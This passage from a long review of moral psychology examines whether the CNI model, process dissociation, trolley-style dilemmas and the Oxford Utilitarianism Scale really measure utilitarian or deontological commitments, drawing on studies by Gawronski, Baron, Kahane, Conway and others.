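To test their suspicion, they asked participants what the person in each dilemma should do, which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either option. Two of the five scenarios in the first experiment, about a ransom for a kidnapped journalist and a student infected with a dangerous virus, came from the original battery. Between 26% and 40% of answers to the relevant versions were perverse by the designers' classification, but only 4% to 9% were perverse by the participants' own judgments of the norms and outcomes. Some participants had added options to the story, such as quarantining the infected student.

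This is good evidence of disagreement, but it probably exaggerates how far disagreement explains the answers. Baron and Goodwin note that people may adjust their view of the norms and outcomes to match a choice they have already made. In the second experiment, they designed eight dilemmas so that norms and outcomes always favored opposite choices, yet participants tended to see them as favoring the same one. Carelessness also contributed, since people who answered faster gave more perverse answers.

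In their 2020 reply, Gawronski and colleagues argue that perverse answers are irrelevant because N measures whether answers change when the norm changes, and people can respond to a norm without consciously thinking about it. They checked for these changes in each scenario in the 2017 data. Changing the consequences had the intended overall effect in all six scenarios. Changing the norm generally had the intended effect in five, but in the ransom scenario it had no significant effect in six studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They recommended dropping that scenario. Without it, only one of 24 group comparisons changed from significant to non-significant, and they had not relied on that one in the original article.

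They also note that the model fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies, and that N was above zero in every study except among the people highest in psychopathy. Baron and Goodwin accepted in 2021 that the model fits well, but called these weak tests, because an average N above zero requires only that most participants answer as the designers expect. A minority who read the cases differently could still produce a difference between groups.

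The equations support them on fit. The model fits four proportions with three parameters, so the fit test mainly checks whether consequences make the same difference when a norm forbids the act as when a norm requires it (p₁ − p₂ = p₃ − p₄). Averaging over scenarios can hide large departures from this equality. In the first 2017 study, consequences changed the acceptance rate in a torture scenario by 49 percentage points when the norm forbade the act and by 24 points when it required the act. Across all six scenarios, the averages were 22 and 19 points, and the model fitted well.

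### Whether the parameters mean what they are called

The critics' objection to the I parameter is partly philosophical. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and someone who follows it will tend not to act. If people dislike acting and so reject a vaccine that kills fewer children than the disease does, they are still rejecting the utilitarian answer. Baron and Goodwin therefore regard a preference for inaction as one explanation of deontological judgments, not an alternative to them.

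Gawronski and colleagues largely agreed. They accepted that I may reflect an aversion to causing harm as well as a general habit of doing nothing, and that their names for N and I could mislead. But they maintain that the two patterns are worth separating because they lead to opposite answers when a norm requires action. The critics conceded that it is also reasonable to restrict "deontological" to moral considerations. So a high I does not show that a person lacks deontological convictions, and Dan, whose I is .7, might have a strong one.

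The dispute about N is harder to settle. The norm against killing a patient is probably stronger than the norm of stopping a colleague from killing one. Gawronski and colleagues accept this but say the model can handle it, because someone who obeys prohibitions more readily than requirements will have a higher I. Baron and Goodwin reply that N will then be too low. In one of their examples, a group has a C of .40, an N of .67 and an I of .50. If the required acts become less compelling and people accept 20 percentage points fewer of them, N falls to .33 and I rises to .75, even though nobody has become less opposed to killing.

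Another problem is that the order of the steps is arbitrary. The model places consequences before norms, but a version with norms first fits the data equally well. The choice seems to matter little for comparisons between groups. Gawronski and colleagues re-analysed the 2017 studies with norms first and found the same result in 21 of 24 comparisons, and all the group differences they interpret kept the same direction. Baron and Goodwin had reported a reversal, but they found it using PD equations, an analysis they later called misguided.

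The order matters more for describing one person. With consequences first, Clara has a C of .30 and an N of .40, so she appears more sensitive to norms than to consequences. With norms first, the same answers give her an N of .28 and a C of .42, so she appears more sensitive to consequences. A program that labelled her by the larger score would classify her as a deontologist under the first order and a utilitarian under the second.

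Clearer dilemmas would not solve this. In 2021, Baron and Goodwin wrote cases in which one medical test would save 1,000 lives and be available to everyone, while another would save 1,100 but be available to only half the population. The norm was equal treatment, and either test could be the existing plan. Perverse answers, which go against both norms and consequences, largely disappeared among their 118 participants. But if there were none at all and people sided with the norm in half of the conflicts, C would be .5, N would be 1, and the model could not estimate I, because no answers would be left for it to explain. If the model put norms before consequences, N would be .5 and C would be 1. The model can separate the three influences only when a fair number of answers are perverse, and the meaning of those answers is in dispute.

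Gawronski and colleagues nevertheless have evidence that the parameters capture something real. They estimated C, N and I from half of the 48-dilemma battery and used them to predict pro-sacrifice answers in the other half. A higher N predicted fewer such answers in all eight analyses, a higher C predicted more in seven, and a higher I predicted fewer in only four. Together the parameters explained between 16% and 27% of the variation. A simple count of pro-sacrifice answers therefore seems to mix these influences, though most of the variation has other sources or is noise.

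### Whether one C and one N are enough

The model uses one value of C for all four kinds of dilemma and one value of N for both prohibitions and requirements. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested this assumption, which also underlies PD, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*. The usual dilemmas provide only four proportions, too few to estimate a separate C for each kind of dilemma and a separate N for each kind of norm. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer therefore let participants skip any dilemma they were uncertain about. With three possible answers, each kind of dilemma provides two independent proportions, eight in total.

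In an experiment with 486 people, both C and N varied across the kinds of dilemma, and a second experiment replicated the result. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, find the variation in C unsurprising because the stakes differ. In the transplant scenario, the organs save five lives in some versions and prevent health problems in others, so there is no reason to expect people to respond to both with equal probability. The best-fitting version of the extended model had eight parameters instead of four: four values of C, two of N, one of I and one for skipping. Because this version uses eight parameters to fit eight proportions, average answers could hardly contradict it, but the evidence against a single C and a single N is strong.

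The first extension treats a skipped dilemma as one in which neither consequences nor norms influenced the person. But someone might also skip a dilemma because both influenced her and she could not decide between them. The 2026 article adds a step for such conflicts and reports evidence in favour of letting people skip a dilemma when they feel conflicted.

In the first article, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also found that primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative side of the trait, completely accounted for the relationship between gender and the CNI scores. This analysis is correlational and cannot establish the cause, but it suggests that women's apparently greater sensitivity to norms may largely reflect a difference in callousness.

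### Reflection and sensitivity to norms

According to dual-process theory, people who think harder should give more weight to outcomes. Ng, Luke and Gawronski tested this with the 48-dilemma battery in three experiments, which Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. The final samples had 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants thought about reasons for their answers, while others relied on their intuitions. Thinking about reasons raised N in all three experiments but raised C only in the second. It shifted I toward action in the first experiment and toward inaction in the second, and had no significant effect on I in the third.

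One interpretation is that people reason about moral norms and don't just react to them with automatic emotion. But reading the dilemmas more carefully could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a group accepts half of the acts when norms and consequences conflict, and gives perverse answers 20% of the time when they agree. Its C is .30 and its N is .43. If greater care reduces the perverse answers to 10% and changes nothing else, C rises to .40 and N to .67. N rises more simply because norms come second in the model.

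Two findings count against this explanation. Differences in response time did not consistently account for the effect, and people in the third experiment who reflected on their intuitions did not show a similar rise in N. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, so it is unclear whether participants were weighing norms, working out consequences or just noticing details they would otherwise have missed.

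## Whether sacrificial choices measure utilitarianism

Process dissociation (PD) and the CNI model describe how a person responds to outcomes and to harm across a set of dilemmas. They don't establish whether that pattern of responses is utilitarian. Even a test free of random error could be measuring a concern that most moral frameworks share, or a callousness that none of them recommends.

### Five routes to one answer

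Throwing the switch, so that the trolley kills one person instead of five, fits act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its total effect on welfare. It also fits Ross's theory and threshold deontology, and it fits the doctrine of double effect because the one death is a side effect. A person who does not mind killing also has no reason to refuse.

The table compares these views on four cases, assuming the acts have no further effects. In the donation case, a person gives most of a comfortable income to save the lives of strangers in distant countries.

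| View | Switch | Footbridge | Transplant | Large donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | required | required | required | required |
| Threshold deontology | permitted if five lives pass the threshold | permitted if five lives pass the threshold | permitted if five lives pass the threshold | usually optional |
| Ross's weighing of duties | probably permitted | depends on the weighing | probably wrong, as a surgeon also has duties to her patient | some help required, perhaps not this much |
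| Double effect | permitted | wrong | wrong | no verdict |
| Indifference to harm | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | not required |

Every view can allow throwing the switch. The footbridge and transplant cases separate utilitarians from believers in double effect, but not from people who are indifferent to harm or have a low threshold. The donation case separates utilitarians from the indifferent, but it isn't enough alone either, since some religious moralities also demand great sacrifices for strangers. Only the utilitarian answers "required" in all four columns, and a quiz made up of trolley cases leaves out the donation column.

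Most studies ask whether the sacrifice is "acceptable" or "appropriate". Kahane points out that this wording cannot separate people who think the sacrifice is required, as utilitarianism implies, from people who think it is optional. He cites a study in which more reflective people were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but no more likely to call it required.

A tester could learn more by varying the number of lives saved and seeing where each person's answer changes. A utilitarian must accept killing one person to save two, or 50 to save 51, and Kahane doubts that more than a tiny handful of people would. He thinks most people would push the man off the footbridge to save a thousand lives, so those who refuse to do it for five may just need more lives to be at stake. Someone indifferent to harm might accept the killing even when it saved no extra lives.

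Many later studies used only "high-conflict" dilemmas, on which participants disagree. Because almost everyone rejects the transplant, these studies left that case out, although it distinguishes utilitarianism from its rivals about as clearly as any case can.

### The link with callousness

Some people seem to reach the pro-sacrifice answer through indifference. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 students 14 sacrificial dilemmas, including the switch, footbridge and transplant cases. The students rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each sacrifice and completed three personality questionnaires. The first measured psychopathy, meaning low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking in ordinary people rather than a clinical diagnosis, with items such as "I like to see fist-fights". The second measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to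 others. The third measured how meaningful people find life, because Bartels and Pizarro reasoned that someone who finds it meaningless might treat five deaths against one as just a maths problem.

Favouring the sacrifice correlated positively with psychopathy (.38), Machiavellianism (.35) and meaninglessness (.21). These correlations remained significant after adjustment for gender and for the wish to make a good impression. When all three traits were used together as predictors, psychopathy and Machiavellianism each still predicted the answers, but meaninglessness did not.

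For each trait, only the minority of students who scored high tended to favour the sacrifices overall. The correlations are substantial for personality research, but psychopathy accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the answers. A tester could not infer from a pro-sacrifice answer either that someone is callous or that she is a utilitarian.

Bartels and Pizarro criticized psychologists who treat the utilitarian answer as correct and other answers as errors. By that standard, more callous people would tend to make fewer moral errors. They did not conclude that utilitarianism is false or that its supporters are callous, and they allowed that people can also reach the utilitarian answer through careful reasoning. But they gave the example of a man who likes the idea of pushing someone off a footbridge, whether or not it saves anybody. His answer would give us little reason to think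 he believes in utilitarianism.

In nine of the 14 dilemmas, the sacrifice saves the chooser as well as other people, which complicates their results. In one, a submarine captain can shoot an injured crewman so that there is enough oxygen for everyone else, including himself. Choosing the sacrifice has an average correlation of .27 with both psychopathy and Machiavellianism across these nine dilemmas, but only .15 and .09 across the other five. Three of those five involve flipping a switch, which may disturb people less, so the fairest comparison is with the footbridge and the transplant, where the chooser harms someone directly and gains nothing. In these two, the correlations are still .20 and .22 for psychopathy, but only .06 and .04 for Machiavellianism. The link with psychopathy therefore seems real in the standard cases, while much of the link with Machiavellianism may come from a readiness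 to save oneself.

Bartels and Pizarro checked their results on seven dilemmas that philosophers had judged to set utilitarianism against deontology, and all three correlations remained significant. But in three of those dilemmas, the sacrifice also saves the person making the choice.

### Whether the answers go with concern for everyone

A person could be both cold and sincerely committed to the greater good. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2014) tested for that commitment directly in four online studies with American participants, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. They reasoned that if pro-sacrifice answers reflect concern for the greater good, people who give more of them should be more inclined than others to help strangers and treat everyone's interests alike, even if no one follows utilitarian theory consistently.

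In the first study, 194 people answered four footbridge-style dilemmas and rated how acceptable six kinds of business misconduct were, such as an executive padding an expense account by about $3,000 a year. Those who accepted more sacrifices were more lenient about the misconduct (r = .25) and scored higher on psychopathy (r = .29). After the researchers controlled for psychopathy, accepting sacrifices was no longer significantly correlated with leniency, but people who rated the sacrifices as less wrong were still somewhat more lenient (|r| = .16). As Kahane and colleagues acknowledge, a utilitarian might also reject some conventional rules about property or fairness, so leniency alone does not show that someone lacks concern for the greater good.

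The second study, with 283 people, measured that concern more directly. Participants said how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give to a charity for people in poor countries, how closely they identified with all humanity, and whether they agreed with three forms of egoism. People who gave more pro-sacrifice answers said they would donate slightly less (r = −.12) and agreed more with rational egoism, the view that an action is rational only if it serves one's own interest (r = .16). Their answers were not significantly related to identification with humanity (r = −.10) or to the other two forms of egoism, the views that people are only ever selfish and that it is right to be so. After controlling for psychopathy, Kahane and colleagues found no association between pro-sacrifice answers and donations or identification with humanity.

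They concluded that a calculating, egoist outlook often drives pro-sacrifice answers. But in four of the study's eight dilemmas, the sacrifice also saved the person choosing, and the correlations they published let us separate those dilemmas from the other four.

| Correlation of accepting the sacrifice with | When it also saves the chooser | When it saves only others |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | .24 | .16 |
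| Rational egoism | .19 | .09 |
| Imaginary donation | −.18 | −.04 |
| Identification with humanity | −.10 | −.09 |

The links with egoism and smaller donations come mostly from dilemmas where the person choosing has a selfish reason to accept the sacrifice. Neither link is significant in cases like the footbridge. The evidence that ordinary trolley answers reflect egoism is therefore weak, though these answers also show no positive link with generosity.

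The last two studies used only dilemmas in which the sacrifice saves other people. In the third study, 190 participants answered questions based on the writings of well-known utilitarians, including whether well-off Westerners must help people in poor countries and whether we should make sacrifices for future generations. Agreement with the utilitarian views had almost no correlation with accepting the sacrifice (.01) or with ratings of how wrong it was (−.03). Yet these views correlated with one another, and people who held them offered more of an imaginary bonus to charity (r = .49). The questions evidently measured a real set of attitudes that the trolley answers did not capture.

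One explanation may be that some participants have utilitarian leanings but think foreign aid is useless. Kahane and colleagues therefore gave the 232 people in their fourth study seven cases that state which choice does more good. One is a choice between saving one's own mother and saving an important peace negotiator, and another is between buying a car and helping disaster victims. Ratings in these cases still barely correlated with ratings of the sacrificial dilemmas (−.04), and controlling for psychopathy made little difference.

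Participants could also give away part of a real bonus of up to $1. The amount they gave was not significantly related to their answers to the sacrificial dilemmas or to the new cases, which were the researchers' own measure of utilitarian attitudes. The average gift was 36 cents and 41% of participants gave nothing, which left little variation to predict.

With about 200 people in a study, an observed correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about .17. If the measures are unreliable, the true correlation could be somewhat stronger. The third and fourth studies therefore make a strong relationship very unlikely but cannot exclude a weak one, which would be of little use to a quiz that labels individuals.

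### Why a concern for numbers need not be utilitarian

In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane argues that people who accept the sacrifice are usually applying ordinary morality. Most people think they have a duty to help others and that saving many lives is better than saving few. Philosophers call this the duty of beneficence, and even Kantian ethics includes it. Kahane thinks it is a mistake to call this concern the utilitarian part of ordinary morality, because utilitarianism is distinctive in being impartial and always demanding the most good possible.

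Setting aside a rule against killing does not make someone a utilitarian either. Utilitarians reject every rule that stands in the way of the greater good, but almost everyone rejects some of these rules. Libertarians, for instance, reject some rules about distributing wealth, and socialists reject some about property. Kahane and colleagues compare the mistake to calling it an "atheist judgment" when someone sees nothing wrong with eating pork, a view most Christians share with atheists.

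Many people who accept the sacrifice probably still believe in the rule against killing, but judge that five lives outweigh it in this emergency.

This argument also applies to the U parameter in process dissociation. Imagine a threshold deontologist whose threshold is low enough that she accepts every harmful act in the test that does more good than damage, and rejects all the others. Her U is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible score, and an act utilitarian gets the same. The two would disagree about killing one person to save two, giving away most of their income, and whether a parent may favour her own child, but the test covers none of these. U measures how much outcomes affect a person's answers within the range of stakes in the dilemmas, and a deontologist can be highly sensitive to outcomes in that range.

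Pro-sacrifice answers also do not look especially impartial. Kahane cites studies in which people's willingness to make the sacrifice depended on whether the people involved were compatriots or foreigners, or relatives or strangers. A utilitarian would treat these differences as irrelevant unless they changed total welfare. However, these results are averages, so a small group of respondents could still be impartial.

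### The reply from process dissociation

In *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018), Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood, Joshua Greene and another co-author answered the 2014 studies with seven of their own. They first argued that their critics were using the word "utilitarian" differently. Conway's group calls a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the motive. In his exchange with Kahane, Conway again compares this to choosing a home, saying that a house is still a house no matter why the buyer chose it.

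Conway and colleagues also distinguished five levels at which a judgment might be utilitarian, which Everett and Kahane (2020), in *Switching Tracks?*, summarize as follows:

1. The judgment agrees with utilitarianism, for whatever reason.
2. The person reached it by calculating the total benefit.
3. It reflects a genuine concern for the greater good in that situation.
4. It reflects a general concern for the greater good.
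5. The person is applying an explicit utilitarian theory.

Any pro-sacrifice answer in a well-designed dilemma reaches the first level. A label such as "You are a utilitarian" suggests the fourth or fifth.

The first two studies examined philosophers, and their data include the 273 people with advanced philosophy degrees whose answers partly matched their stated theories. Conway also cites two later studies by Nick Byrd, in which philosophers who favoured consequentialism over deontology were more likely to throw the switch in the trolley case. These relationships would be hard to explain if pro-sacrifice answers had nothing to do with utilitarianism. They are weaker evidence about everyone else, because philosophers who accept the theory know that it has implications for trolleys, charity and animals, and can make their answers fit. Everett and Kahane note that a permissive attitude to harm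 and an impartial concern for welfare occur together in trained philosophers but appear to be separate in the general public.

The other five studies examined lay people. With the conventional scoring, which treats "utilitarian" and "deontological" answers as opposites, Conway and colleagues reproduced many of their critics' main findings. But with PD, antisocial traits were associated with lower D scores, not with higher U scores. In his exchange with Kahane, Conway reports that people with these traits also had lower U scores, though the difference was smaller than for D. They accept more sacrifices because they mind the harm less, as the CNI results on psychopathy also suggest.

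Conway and colleagues also have evidence that concern for outcomes can be moral. People who care about being moral tend to score higher on both U and D, as do people who feel strongly that harm is wrong or who dislike seeing others suffer. Patil and colleagues found a link between reasoning and utilitarian solutions, which is also evidence against attributing those solutions to callousness.

People who care more about being moral score higher on U, which is good evidence that pro-sacrifice judgments express more than callousness. But the PD findings support only part of what lies behind those judgments. They don't validate the simple count that a quiz reports, because that count still rises when someone cares less about harm.

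### Whether the concern reaches beyond the dilemmas

Everett and Kahane accept that process dissociation can separate people who are merely indifferent to harm from people who care about saving more lives. They object that its utilitarian score, U, falls well short of measuring utilitarianism, because almost every moral theory holds that it is better to save more lives. They also know of no evidence that people with higher U scores are more impartial about whose lives they save.

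Their main objection is that, in the 2018 studies themselves, U was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with other moral views, such as that rich people should do more for poor countries or that we must act on climate change for the sake of future generations. Conway and colleagues acknowledged this and said that U reflects a wish to limit harm in the situation at hand, not a drive to do the most good everywhere. The evidence for lay people therefore supports the third level of their own five-level scale and counts against the fourth.

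The missing correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because U is so noisy. If the true correlation between U and concern for distant strangers were .30, the observed correlation would be only about .14, given reliabilities of .30 for U and .75 for the questionnaire. A study could easily miss a correlation that small. Noise does not explain the negative correlations well, however, and the 2014 studies also found no positive relationship using different measures.

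Everett and Kahane also argue that different psychological processes produce judgments about sacrificing people and judgments about helping strangers. People with more empathic concern tend to accept fewer sacrifices but give more utilitarian answers about helping strangers, so whether empathic people look less utilitarian depends on which questions they are asked. Everett and Kahane also cite an experiment in which prompting people to rely on intuition reduced pro-sacrifice answers but had no comparable effect on judgments about self-sacrifice and impartial concern. That experiment is weaker support, because Rehren's pooled analysis found no average effect of such manipulations on sacrificial judgments.

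Simpson's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2024), applied PD to dilemmas in which the chooser must sacrifice herself and to dilemmas in which she must sacrifice someone else. Earlier evidence linked reflection to accepting the sacrifice of others, but the evidence on self-sacrifice was mixed. Simpson concludes that reflection drives utilitarian judgment in both. If so, the two kinds of judgment share at least one source, contrary to what Everett and Kahane thought likely.

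The two kinds of judgment can share a source and still be only weakly correlated across people. If reflection correlated .30 with each kind and nothing else connected them, they would correlate only .30 × .30 = .09 with each other. A tester who knew that someone would push a stranger off the footbridge could then predict very little about whether she would jump herself. Self-sacrifice in a sudden emergency also differs from giving up much of one's income every year for people one will never meet.

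An impartial answer to a question about helping strangers is no clearer a sign of utilitarianism than a willingness to push the man, because it may come from caring little about family and friends. In the fourth of the 2014 studies, people high in psychopathy were less inclined to favour family and country over the greater good (r = .19), presumably because they have weaker attachments. Everett and Kahane recognize this problem and suggest adapting PD to identify people who answer impartially for this reason.

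### What the two sides now agree on

In their exchange, Conway and Kahane both reject the idea that answers to trolley dilemmas reveal whether an ordinary person is a utilitarian or a deontologist. They agree that few people apply a moral theory to these cases, and that callousness and careful thought can lead to the same answer. They also agree that a person's willingness to push someone off a footbridge is little or no guide to whether they would give up their own money, well-being or life for others. Conway and colleagues later wrote, in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* (2024), that the PD parameters describe patterns of responding and do not reflect philosophical commitments.

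Everett and Kahane still disagree with Conway about vocabulary and about how much attention the dilemmas deserve. They want researchers to call the answers "pro-sacrificial", because naming an answer after a theory suggests that it is connected with the rest of the theory. Conway thinks it is reasonable to call an answer utilitarian if it agrees with utilitarianism, provided that nobody reads a motive or a philosophy into it. A journal article can meet that condition by defining its terms, but a quiz result that reads only "You are a utilitarian" encourages people to make the inference that both sides reject, from the answers to a motive or a philosophy.

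Conway also argues that we need to understand how people make sacrificial choices because they are common outside the laboratory. Hospitals ration care, for example, and judges imprison dangerous offenders. Kahane agrees that such choices are worth studying but doubts that dilemmas about runaway trolleys are the best way to study them, since a doctor who actively killed one patient to save five would be committing murder. He would also give more attention to other dilemmas, such as whether to take a luxury cruise or donate the money to charities that save lives.

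## The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Sacrificial dilemmas test a person's attitude to harming some people to save others, but not whether she thinks strangers matter as much as her own family. Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (OUS) to measure both attitudes. Its instrumental harm subscale measures how readily a person approves of harming innocent people to achieve a greater good. Its impartial beneficence subscale measures how strongly she believes that everyone's well-being counts equally, even when this requires great sacrifices from her and those close to her.

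### Nine statements and two scores

The scale has no stories about trolleys. People read nine general statements and rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about impartial beneficence:

- A person must sacrifice her own leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency.
- We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure.
- People should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them.
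- Failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them.
- It is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if a donation would help others a great deal.

The other four are about instrumental harm:

- It is right to harm an innocent person if this is a necessary means to helping several others.
- Political oppression should be used for a short time if nothing else will secure people's overall well-being.
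- Torturing an innocent person is permissible if it is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.
- Innocent people sometimes have to die as collateral damage so that more people survive.

The published questionnaire, *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, alternates the two kinds of statement and includes an instruction to average the ratings within each subscale. Researchers can also average all nine ratings into a total, which gives impartial beneficence slightly more weight because five of the nine statements measure it.

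Most of these statements describe something as required, necessary or wrong, which avoids the ambiguity of "acceptable" in the dilemmas. But some would still appeal to non-utilitarians. Collateral damage is a side effect, so a believer in double effect could agree that it is sometimes necessary. In the torture statement, torturing one person would prevent hundreds of deaths, which may be enough for a threshold deontologist to agree.

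### How the researchers chose the statements

Kahane and colleagues first collected more than 200 items from earlier studies, most of them variants of the trolley cases. They then searched the philosophical literature for other points on which utilitarians disagree with common-sense morality. After removing duplicates and unclear items, they had 94 statements.

Eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer and several opponents of utilitarianism, rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement would separate utilitarian from non-utilitarian views. The researchers reworded some statements and dropped the least useful. That left 77, which they gave to 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

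They analysed the answers with factor analysis, which identifies groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, if people who agree with the kidney statement also tend to agree with the leg statement, the two probably belong to the same group, or factor. They found four factors: impartial beneficence, instrumental harm, traditional morality, and truth-telling and promise-keeping.

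The researchers then removed statements from each group to try to meet statistical standards they had set in advance. The resulting short scale fits the data well but leaves out some revealing questions. One was whether it would be better to save three strangers' children than one's own child. Another, close to Foot's case of the judge, was whether it is OK to jail an innocent person to prevent deadly riots.

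They also dropped two whole factors. One, traditional morality, included the claims that some consensual and harmless sexual acts are inherently wrong, and that criminals should get the punishment they deserve even if it deters nobody. A model with this third factor did not meet their standard for fit. They also argued that rejecting traditional rules does not indicate utilitarianism, because libertarians, secular liberals and many modern Kantians reject them too. They dropped the other factor, truth-telling, because it also fitted poorly and because few people think that lying is always wrong, so allowing some lies does not set utilitarians apart.

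This argument is right about people who reject the traditional rules but leaves out those who accept them. Someone who thinks a harmless sexual act is inherently wrong is not a utilitarian, yet she could score 7 on both subscales. Some people with such views may well score close to 7 on one subscale. In a later sample of 282, more religious people were much less willing to reject traditional morality (r = −.48) but scored slightly higher on impartial beneficence (r = .15).

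The scale has other gaps. None of the nine statements mentions animals, whose welfare counts for classical utilitarians. Three of the five impartial beneficence statements are about self-sacrifice, and only one is directly about favouring friends and family. Kahane and colleagues acknowledge that the scale does not directly test whether people think they must always do the most good possible.

### Nearly unrelated in most people, closely linked in philosophers

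Classical utilitarians accept both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, so if people simply varied in how utilitarian they were, the two scores should rise together. The correlation was only .04 in the sample of 960 and .14 in the later sample of 282. Other researchers have found similar results with translated versions of the scale. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of .04 among 378 people, and *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (Carron, Blanc and colleagues, 2023) reports .07 among 552 French speakers.

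The correlation was much higher, at .75, among 81 people trained in moral philosophy. One score therefore accounts for about 56% of the variation in the other among these philosophers, compared with 2% or less in the two original lay samples. The total score is also a good summary of the philosophers' views, as it correlated .76 with their ratings, from 1 to 10, of how close their own views were to classical utilitarianism.

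The correlation of .75 may be somewhat too high for philosophers in general. Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and groups that lean against it, such as the Anscombe Bioethics Centre. A sample with many people at both ends and fewer in the middle tends to produce stronger correlations. Philosophers can also make their answers fit their theory, as they can with the dilemmas. But neither point is likely to explain the whole difference between .14 and .75.

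Kahane and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Studying ethics may lead people to connect the two ideas, or moral philosophy may attract people who already accept or reject both. The correlation was about as high among graduate students (.74) as among more senior philosophers (.78), so if training is responsible, most of its effect must come early.

For everyone else, the total score combines two nearly unrelated attitudes. Suppose Emma strongly favours helping strangers but opposes harming anyone as a means to an end, while Felix has the opposite views.

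| | Impartial beneficence (5 statements) | Instrumental harm (4 statements) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 6.0 | 1.5 | (5 × 6.0 + 4 × 1.5)/9 = 4 |
| Felix | 2.0 | 6.5 | (5 × 2.0 + 4 × 6.5)/9 = 4 |

Two people can disagree on almost every item and still both have an overall score of 4. Someone who answers "neither agree nor disagree" to all nine items gets the same score.

Very high totals are more informative. A person who gives every impartial beneficence statement a 7 and every instrumental harm statement a 1 has a total of only 4.3, so nobody can get a 6 without agreeing with many statements of both kinds. But only 4% to 5% of people had a total of 5 or more, and the lay averages were 3.58 and 3.50. Most people's totals are in the range where very different profiles give the same result.

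The total correlates strongly with each subscale, at .81 for impartial beneficence and .70 for instrumental harm in the sample of 282. But any sum correlates with its parts, so these figures don't show that the scale measures one thing. Two uncorrelated subscales with the same spread of scores would still correlate with the total at about .78 and .63.

In a blog post about the scale, Kahane and colleagues advise researchers to focus on the two subscale scores rather than the total. They still defend keeping both subscales in one questionnaire, because the two belong together in utilitarian theory and a person who scores high on both is more utilitarian than someone who merely tolerates harm. This is a reason to ask all nine questions, but not to reduce the answers to one number. A result like the one Zohny received from the quiz, "You are very utilitarian!", should be based on both scores.

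### What goes with each score

The 282 people in the later sample also completed other questionnaires and judged several dilemmas. The table shows how their answers correlated with the two subscales. The signs in the row on sacrificial dilemmas are reversed from the original, so a positive number means that people who scored higher on the subscale were more accepting of the sacrifice.

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
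|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.09 | .30 |
| Empathic concern | .33 | −.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | .33 | −.19 |
| Imaginary donation to charity | .40 | .03 |
| Accepting the harm in sacrificial dilemmas | .21 | .32 |
| Putting the greater good before self or country | .50 | .07 |
| Agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarianism | .37 | .13 |

People who scored high on the impartial beneficence subscale tended to be more empathic and said they would give more of an imaginary $100 bonus to charity. Those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to be less empathic and more callous, and were no more generous than others. The total score correlates .14 with empathic concern, which suggests that utilitarians are slightly more empathic than other people and obscures the fact that the two subscales relate to empathy in opposite directions.

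Carron and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in France. Instrumental harm correlated .28 with psychopathy and −.15 with empathic concern, while the correlations for impartial beneficence were .01 and .29. They also describe a Turkish study in which the signs were reversed, so that people high in impartial beneficence were more psychopathic and less empathic. They suggest that culture may explain the reversal, but note that the Turkish participants were all students. One such result doesn't establish that the profiles differ in Turkey, but it is a reason not to assume that they hold everywhere.

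The text of the original article differs from its tables on some of these figures. It gives .09 instead of −.09 for psychopathy and impartial beneficence, .16 instead of .13 for the explicit statement and instrumental harm, and −.06 instead of .06 for religiosity and instrumental harm. The tables are probably right. The total is a weighted average of the subscales, so its correlation with another measure follows from theirs. For psychopathy, the table's −.09 and .30 imply a correlation of .11 with the total, which matches the published value. The text's .09 would imply .24. None of these differences affects the main conclusions.

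### How far the scale agrees with dilemmas and explicit beliefs

Trolley-style dilemmas and the instrumental harm subscale should correlate strongly if they measure the same attitude. With three dilemmas based on cases like the footbridge, the correlation was only .32, so each measure accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other, too little for a researcher to substitute one for the other. But the size of the overlap is uncertain, because Ambrasė and colleagues used the same three dilemmas in Germany and found a correlation of .64, or about 41% of the variation. Even with that correlation, many people could score high on one measure and low on the other.

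Impartial beneficence also correlated with accepting the sacrifice, at .21 in the original study and .13 in Germany. This puzzled Kahane and colleagues, whose earlier studies had found no link between pro-sacrifice answers and impartial concern. They suggest that the wording may matter, since the new dilemmas were about what a named character should do and the old ones about what "you" should do. Answers to sacrificial dilemmas seem to carry a little information about impartial beneficence, but far too little to estimate one person's score.

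The researchers also wrote an explicit statement of utilitarianism and asked people how much they agreed with it. According to the statement, an act is right only if it leads to the most happiness and least suffering for all sentient beings, our own families never count for more than anyone else, and breaking a rule is always right if the outcome is better. Agreement correlated .35 with the total score. This is evidence that the scale is related to the theory, but the total score leaves 88% of the variation in agreement unexplained. In Germany, people read descriptions of utilitarianism and deontology and then rated how utilitarian they considered themselves. Those ratings correlated .40 with the total score.

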